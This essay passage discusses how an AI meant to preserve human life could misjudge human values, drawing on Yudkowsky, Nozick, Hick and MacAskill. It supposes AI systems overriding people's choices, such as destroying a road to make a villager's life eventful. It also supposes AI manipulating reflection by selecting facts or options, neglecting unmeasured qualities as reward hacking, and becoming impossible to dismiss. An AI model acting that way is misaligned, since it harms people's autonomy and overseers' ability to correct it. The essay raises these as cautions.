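An AI that cares only about happiness will end with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it began with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

Neth therefore proposes that maximising an incomplete goal will eventually make things worse than they are now if people already have some of an omitted good and losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain. Safety seems to meet both conditions in most of the world today. A preserver that maximised eventfulness without regard to safety would thus leave most people worse off than they are now, even if they had wanted somewhat more eventful lives.

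Contentment is especially easy to leave out of a goal learned from text, because contented people give writers little to report. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic idea that workers neglect the parts of a job their employers can't easily measure. Its index for each quality that people care about is the weight an AI gives that quality divided by the weight it should have. If an AI gave eventfulness a weight of 6 instead of 2, the index for eventfulness would be 3. Qualities that developers don't measure at all always have the lowest index, so the AI neglects them most.

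Including everything would not be enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study AIs that care about all the same attributes as people but trade them off differently. Suppose people value calm (a) and excitement (b) at 2a + b, while an AI values them at a + 2b. The harm depends on which combinations are possible:

- If a² + b² can't exceed 100, people would choose about 8.9 of calm and 4.5 of excitement, which they value at 22.4. The AI picks the reverse, which they value at 17.9.
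- If a + b can't exceed 10, people would choose only calm, which they value at 20. The AI picks only excitement, which they value at 10.

Both AIs made the same mistake about the weights, but people lose a fifth of the value they could have had with the first AI and half with the second. Cross and colleagues prove that, for some mistaken trade-offs, an AI will sacrifice one attribute completely, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such an AI.

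### Three tests for telling the errors apart

One test is whether people endorse the outcome on reflection. Investigators would describe a future fully, including who gets hurt, give people time to think and discuss it, and ask for their reasons. The reasons matter because a choice alone reveals little about why someone made it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that when someone prefers one robot's movements to another's, a learner can't tell whether she liked their smoothness, their speed or something irrelevant in the background. Adding people's reasons made this confusion much less common. Similarly, a climber who says she wants a difficult route but not frostbite makes clear that she values the challenge, not the suffering.

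When people reflect on what they want, they can also state conditions that their choices don't show. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people want some things from an AI only if they ask for them, and that simple comparisons don't capture this. Many people may likewise want danger only if they ask for it. Users in the study also sometimes chose answers with more errors, although truthfulness was the quality they requested most.

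The test fails when the people who would object can't answer. Survivors of a war may say it gave their lives meaning, but the people who died in it can't say whether they agree. A persuasive AI could also shape people's reflections by choosing which facts to show them. And someone may sincerely endorse "some adventure" without knowing how much she would want, which leaves it uncertain how much weight to give drama.

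A second test is whether people would choose the future for themselves and their children. This removes the safe distance that lets readers enjoy a disaster. But a person might choose an age of conquest if she imagined herself as the general, so she should have to choose without knowing whether she would be the general or a conscript.

Choices for other people are also hard to interpret. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. But people took more risks for others in personal relationships and fewer in medical decisions. These studies weren't specifically about children, and parents may be more protective. A mountaineer who wouldn't send her daughter up a dangerous peak may still be right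 to value climbing it herself. This difference would suggest that the climb's value depends on choosing the risk.

The third test is whether the preference remains after correcting for reporting bias. Developers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text in which events appear about as often as they happen, then compare what the two models prefer. Reports of aeroplane crashes, for example, would make up far less of the second text. If only the first model preferred eventful futures, the excess of drama in ordinary text probably caused that preference.

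Correcting for how often events happen requires reliable figures, which exist for plane crashes but not for betrayals or pleasant evenings. The correction can also remove evidence of real values, because people write a lot about some rare events that they care about deeply. A wedding takes up one day in a life of perhaps 30,000, so a model that gave every activity its true share of time would learn far more about washing up than about weddings. A preference could also remain after the correction and still be wrong, because matching the frequency of events doesn't teach a model which of them people had accepted.

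None of the tests is decisive, but investigators can combine them by changing one feature of a future at a time. They could vary the amount of one kind of event, then hold the amount fixed and vary whether people had accepted it.

| What people say about the AI's preferred future | Likely error |
|---|---|
| They want the same kinds of events, but fewer | Too much weight |
| They want the same kinds of events, and more | Too little weight |
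| Some want more and others want fewer | One weight for different people |
| They accept some events and reject others that are just as dramatic | Wrong variable |

An AI may make several of these errors at once. Developers should first check whether it is valuing the wrong variable, because if it counts epidemics and violin lessons as the same thing, reducing its taste for drama will give people fewer of both.

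## What a faithful preserver of human life should aim for

An AI that could tell a challenge like violin lessons from a harm like an epidemic would still need to know what to do with people's lives. Calling it a faithful preserver means little unless we say what it is faithful to. It could try to match what people have written, how they have lived or what they want, and these often conflict.

Suppose a preserver takes charge of a mountain village of 400 people. In the last two centuries, the village has fought one war, which lasted two years, and has otherwise been at peace. Its archive runs to 500 pages, and 350 of them are about the war. They include letters from soldiers, petitions from widows and a long poem about the defence of a bridge. That comes to 175 pages for each year of war and about three-quarters of a page for each year of peace. The villagers ask the preserver to keep their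 way of life going, and it could interpret this request in at least five ways:

| What the preserver is faithful to | What it would do in the village |
|---|---|
| The written record | Keep the village at war most of the time |
| Lives as people actually lived them | Start a two-year war about once every two centuries |
| What people say they want | Do what the villagers ask, even if they have misunderstood something |
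| What people would want if better informed | Do what it predicts they would agree on after learning and thinking more |
| Conditions in which people choose for themselves | Keep the peace, and let villagers stay, change the village or found another |

### The archive and the lives behind it

A preserver that copied the archive's proportions would keep the village at war for seven years in every ten, which no villager has ever experienced. The widows' petitions, like the reports of the Californian forest fire, don't show that anyone wanted the events they describe. The archive is still good evidence of what the villagers care about, as long as the preserver asks why someone wrote each page. The poem suggests that they admire the people who defended the bridge, but the preserver can respect that admiration without arranging another attack on the bridge.

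If the preserver corrected for reporting bias, it would aim for lives as people actually lived them, with war taking up 1% of the time instead of 70%. This describes the village much better, but it is still a poor goal, because how often something happened doesn't show whether anyone wanted it. The villagers have had toothache for two centuries, for example, without wanting it.

In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series on how good the long-term future could be, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. They add that often even the victims didn't see clearly that these were wrong. A preserver that took charge in an earlier century and kept life as it found it would have made those wrongs permanent.

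### What people ask for and what they would want

Asking the villagers avoids this problem, but people can ask for things that defeat their own purposes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so handing him box A does what he asked without helping him. The villagers might likewise ask the preserver to raise their reservoir without knowing that the dam has cracked.

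In that case, the preserver could tell them about the cracks. Yudkowsky's proposal is also meant for harder cases. He suggests that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

A young villager who has read the poem and longs for a war shows how each part might work. If he knew more, he would know that most of the village's dead died of typhus. If he thought longer, he might realise that he wanted comrades and a test of courage, which he could find in a mountain rescue team. If he wishes he were less eager to impress people, the AI would give that eagerness less weight. It would also predict how years of argument with others would change his mind.

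An AI's predictions of what people would want can be weak in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the AI can't predict what someone would want, and "muddle" for cases where the person contradicts himself, for instance by wanting a banana only until he gets one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Where people's predicted wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. It also shouldn't go by majority alone, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

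Yudkowsky adds that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it was 80% sure that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. By the same rule, even if a preserver was fairly sure the villagers' wiser selves would thank it for a harder life, it shouldn't impose one, but it should keep the mountains open to climbers.

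But better-informed people might not agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in the Game of Life, a simple simulation, would eventually die out. It is hard to see how an AI could get from the hunter-gatherer's wishes to the scientist's. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures could turn Fred into people who would make different choices.

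He also accepts that 80% of humanity might agree to deprive the other 20% of any say. He still wouldn't write a list of rights into the first version, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

People also can't check what an AI says about their wiser selves. A villager might hear the preserver's argument for a harder life and refuse, and the preserver might then tell her that her wiser self has agreed. Yudkowsky thinks a refusal settles the matter between humans, who predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering, but that an AI calls for different precautions. However, a preserver that had learned about people from a distorted archive might build the same distortion into its picture of her wiser self, so it seems safer here for the preserver to accept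 her refusal, as a human should.

### Letting people choose among communities

Robert Nozick's approach depends less on predicting what people would want. *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lists dozens of people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and asks what society would be best for all of them. One of his questions is whether it would offer "a serene secure life or one with adventures, challenges, dangers". He finds it incredible that a single answer could suit everyone.

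Nozick's utopia is therefore a framework in which people can set up many kinds of community, join any that will admit them and leave if they wish. A community may have strict rules for its members, but it can't force its way of life on anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the state he defends protects rights and contracts but doesn't redistribute income or use its power to make people moral.

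Nozick argues that even someone who believed in a single best society should want this framework, because people are too complicated for anyone to design that society in advance. He compares the designers of utopias to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which people try many communities and change or abandon the ones they dislike. With a filter, a preserver that wrongly believed people wanted danger would see them leave the dangerous places.

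In the village, people who wanted more adventure could found a settlement near the high pass, while the others stayed on their terraces. Nobody would get a real war, because that would require enemies who hadn't agreed to fight. Nozick wants a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect each person's right to leave.

Nozick develops the idea from a thought experiment in which everyone can imagine a world and its inhabitants, and any inhabitant can leave for a world of their own. As Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, the model assumes that leaving requires no effort or sacrifice. Real people have to learn what other communities are like, pay to move, and leave friends behind. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker answer than "don't join" when a place has changed around someone who has lived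 there for years. He suggests that people could protect themselves with contracts promising compensation for such changes.

A person also needs somewhere to go. In the thought experiment, a community will admit a newcomer only if

U(with the newcomer) ≥ U(without the newcomer),

where U measures how well off its existing members are. Communities compete for people who have a lot to offer, so none can exploit them for long. A frail widower who needs constant care might get no offers at all. The preserver could cover the cost of his care wherever he chose to live, which goes beyond what Nozick's state would do but would make the widower's right to leave worth something.

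### Accepted and imposed hardship

Two villagers, Anna and Bruno, cross the high pass in winter. Anna has planned her journey for a year, while Bruno has to go because the preserver destroyed the valley road to make his life more eventful. They walk through the same snow, and each loses a toe to frostbite. An AI that measured only distance, cold and injury would score the two journeys the same.

Much of the difference between Anna and Bruno is in what they knew and could control. Anna knew how fit she was, chose what weather to go in and could have turned back. Like the parachutists' choice, hers is also evidence of how she wants to live, whereas Bruno's journey isn't evidence of how he wants to live.

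Even if the preserver knew Bruno well enough to choose the journey that would do him most good, choosing for him would still be wrong. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation succeeds, because the decision was hers to make. Anna has the authority to risk her own toes, but the preserver doesn't gain the authority to risk Bruno's by correctly predicting that he will benefit. His gratitude afterwards wouldn't show that he had been free to refuse.

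Someone who thinks only people's welfare matters will reject this argument. She should still want the preserver to ask first, because its beliefs about the benefits of hardship may be wrong. It is also much easier to check whether Bruno agreed to a journey than whether the journey improved his life.

A preserver can respect people's authority without preventing everything they haven't agreed to. Yudkowsky says in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that he once wanted to rule out even the slightest effect on a person without consent. By 2004 he was less sure, because this would remove a great deal of human nature. If Anna stops loving Bruno, she hurts him without his consent, but she is making a decision about her own life. A preserver that arranged their breakup to make Bruno's year more interesting would not have that justification.

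### Where choice is not enough

Children can't yet make most of these decisions. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that looked only at the mind of a six-month-old might find no wish to grow into an adult, because only the parents have that idea. Adults therefore have to impose some difficulties, such as learning to read. A reasonable standard is that these difficulties should leave the child better able to choose later, which swimming lessons do and training as a child soldier does not.

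Even that standard leads to conflict with parents. Nozick thinks someone must make sure children learn about other ways of life, but recognises that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. He leaves the problem unsolved. A preserver would have to either tell the children or let their parents keep them ignorant, so it could not stay neutral.

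Adults who choose danger can harm people who did not. If Anna dies on a climb, her children lose their mother, and rescuers may have risked their lives looking for her. Requiring everyone affected to agree would let her relatives forbid her to climb, change jobs or move away, but ignoring everyone else's agreement would permit armed raids. The villagers can settle many of the cases in between themselves, for example by making climbers pay for the rescue team.

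Some choices can't be reversed. Nozick would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. He would also forbid the wider society from making people wait before they join a new community. That ban seems too strict when the decision is final. Suppose 100 villagers volunteer for an expedition from which nobody can return, and ten of them would change their minds within a month. A month's delay would save those ten from a lifelong mistake, and the other 90 would leave a month later. The case for waiting is weaker if fewer people would change their minds or the delay is longer, and a preserver that kept extending the delay would in effect ban the expedition.

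The preserver can also determine what people choose by deciding what to offer them. If it offered the villagers only a war or a famine, it could truthfully report that most had chosen the war, even though they, like the refugee who heads for the border, had no decent alternative.

It could even shape what they want. In Nozick's thought experiment, someone might imagine a world whose inhabitants want above all to live there, even as slaves, and so would never leave for another. Nozick therefore doesn't allow the imaginer to give people this wish, or a past that the imaginer knows would produce it.

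This rule would leave a human ruler plenty of freedom, because nobody knows much about how an upbringing produces wishes. But a powerful AI might foresee the effects of every lesson, and then the rule could forbid almost anything it did for children. A more workable test is whether people would keep a wish after learning how they came to have it. A villager who discovered that the preserver had filled her childhood with war poems to make her a soldier might well stop wanting to be one.

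### The argument from soul-making

The philosopher of religion John Hick gave the best-developed argument that a benevolent power might leave people in hardship. His book *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) draws on the second-century bishop Irenaeus. Hick thought that God wanted people to develop good characters through their own free choices, and that virtues developed this way are worth more than virtues people are created with. This requires a world in which choices have consequences. If bullets melted before they hit anyone and stolen money always reappeared, nobody could be brave or generous, because nobody would be in danger or need.

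By the same reasoning, a preserver might leave the villagers with avalanches and fevers. This is a better argument than the claim that trouble makes good stories, because courage and compassion are valuable to the people who have them and to the people around them.

One objection to Hick's view is that suffering is distributed in a way that makes little sense as moral education. Some children die before they have developed much character. Hardship breaks some adults, while others become kind without much of it. Hick replied that if people suffered only as much as was good for them, nobody would have a reason to pity or help them. He also believed that moral growth continues after death until everyone reaches a good end. A preserver can't promise this, so it can't make up for letting a child die of fever.

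Another objection is that the people who suffer never agreed to it. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would consent to make all of humanity happy if it required torturing one small child. Alyosha says no. A child with a fever likewise hasn't agreed to be ill so that her neighbours can become more compassionate. Hick could answer that she will be grateful in the end, but Bruno's gratitude did not give the preserver authority over him.

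The argument would also justify less hardship than the world contains. Even in a peaceful village, people have to care for dying parents, admit their mistakes and resist the temptation to cheat. Hick's God stays hidden so that people are free to live as if nobody were watching, but the villagers would know that the preserver could cure the fever, so nursing the sick while it withheld the medicine would be a staged exercise.

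A preserver could leave room for courage without letting people die. If a woman fell into a river, it could let her neighbours try to save her first, and step in only if she was about to drown. The rescuers would know that less depended on them, which would make the rescue less heroic, but the woman would surely accept that.

### A preserver that removes every difficulty

If a preserver responded to these objections by removing all the hardship it could, it would act like the robots in "With Folded Hands", a science-fiction story Yudkowsky mentions. The robots protect people from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty. Such a preserver would fence off the high pass, take away the carpenter's chisels and do the children's homework. Each step might prevent an injury or a few tears. But fencing off the pass would override Anna's decision about her own life, just as ruining the road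 overrode Bruno's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model in the Forethought series to show how one such omission could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They suppose that its value is a product of separate factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N.

If a village scores 0.95 each for safety, health and comfort but only 0.05 for freedom, its value is about 0.04, assuming that value is the product of the four scores. If value were their average instead, it would be about 0.73, only about a quarter below the maximum.

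MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a future full of blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who values achievement and friendship for their own sake might see this future as almost worthless, while a hedonist might see a world of striving as a huge waste of resources that could have supported more bliss. A preserver therefore can't avoid the dispute by making everyone as comfortable as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a society too worried about moral mistakes could become so meddling and cautious that it did great harm itself.

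In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky recalls that his serious proposals had made everything voluntary and carefully controlled so as not to frighten anyone. After imagining a stranger society and liking it, he similarly wondered whether the safe proposals mainly suited people who live with the constant danger of death. The villagers may also want a more dramatic life once they have been safe for long enough, and they could not have it if the preserver had permanently removed every dangerous option.

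Letting people choose between comfort and difficulty would help, but the two choices may not be equally easy to reverse. Someone who takes up climbing can quit after one bad winter, while someone who enters a state of perfect, artificial bliss may never want to leave it. A preserver should therefore treat entering that state as a decision that may be permanent.

### Acting without knowing the right answer

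Since nobody knows exactly how eventful a good future would be, a preserver could try to leave the question open. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that humanity aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it is on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but gets a good education. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways for people to reflect and make decisions together.

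MacAskill contrasts viatopia with a fixed utopia and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. In a comment, a reader named Simon asks when the advice would differ from ordinary problem-solving, since both would promote goods such as wealth and knowledge. The two might differ in the village after a fatal accident on the high pass. Someone who wanted only to prevent the next death might close the pass permanently, while someone who also wanted to keep options open would look for a measure the villagers could later reverse.

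One such measure, which MacAskill recommends in the Forethought series, is to have major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and Intelsat, a multinational project to build a satellite network. Intelsat began with interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

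MacAskill warns that people may spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a renewal is due. A temporary rule can also have permanent effects. If the preserver closed the pass for 20 years, the village might lose its guides, and a generation that had never climbed might renew the ban without knowing what it was giving up. An expiry date also doesn't help villagers who die while a bad rule is in force.

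Consulting the villagers would catch some mistakes before anyone suffered from them, especially if the preserver took refusals more seriously than requests. The villagers would need sources of information that the preserver didn't control. But the preserver can consult only people who are alive, and they might vote to forbid something their grandchildren would value. Yudkowsky doubts that the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

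Variety between communities limits how many people a single mistake can harm. If the preserver overestimated how much danger people wanted in one settlement, its members could leave, and people in other settlements would learn from the result. In his comment on MacAskill's essay, Simon suggests encouraging many types of society and trying to ensure that the ones that spread are those where people fare well. Ensuring this would be difficult, because a community can also grow by having more children or by keeping its members ignorant of the alternatives. Variety offers little protection against an infection that starts in one settlement and reaches all the others.

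All of these safeguards would last only as long as the preserver allowed them, unless people could dismiss it. Yudkowsky thinks the developers of a powerful AI shouldn't steer it towards results they happen to like, but should be able to switch it off until they make the final decision to let it run. The villagers would have reason to want a switch that kept working after that decision. They would also need to be able to manage without the preserver. If it had looked after their dam for 50 years and nobody else understood how the dam worked, they could not dismiss it without risking a flood, so it would have to teach some of them engineering and let them do the repairs.
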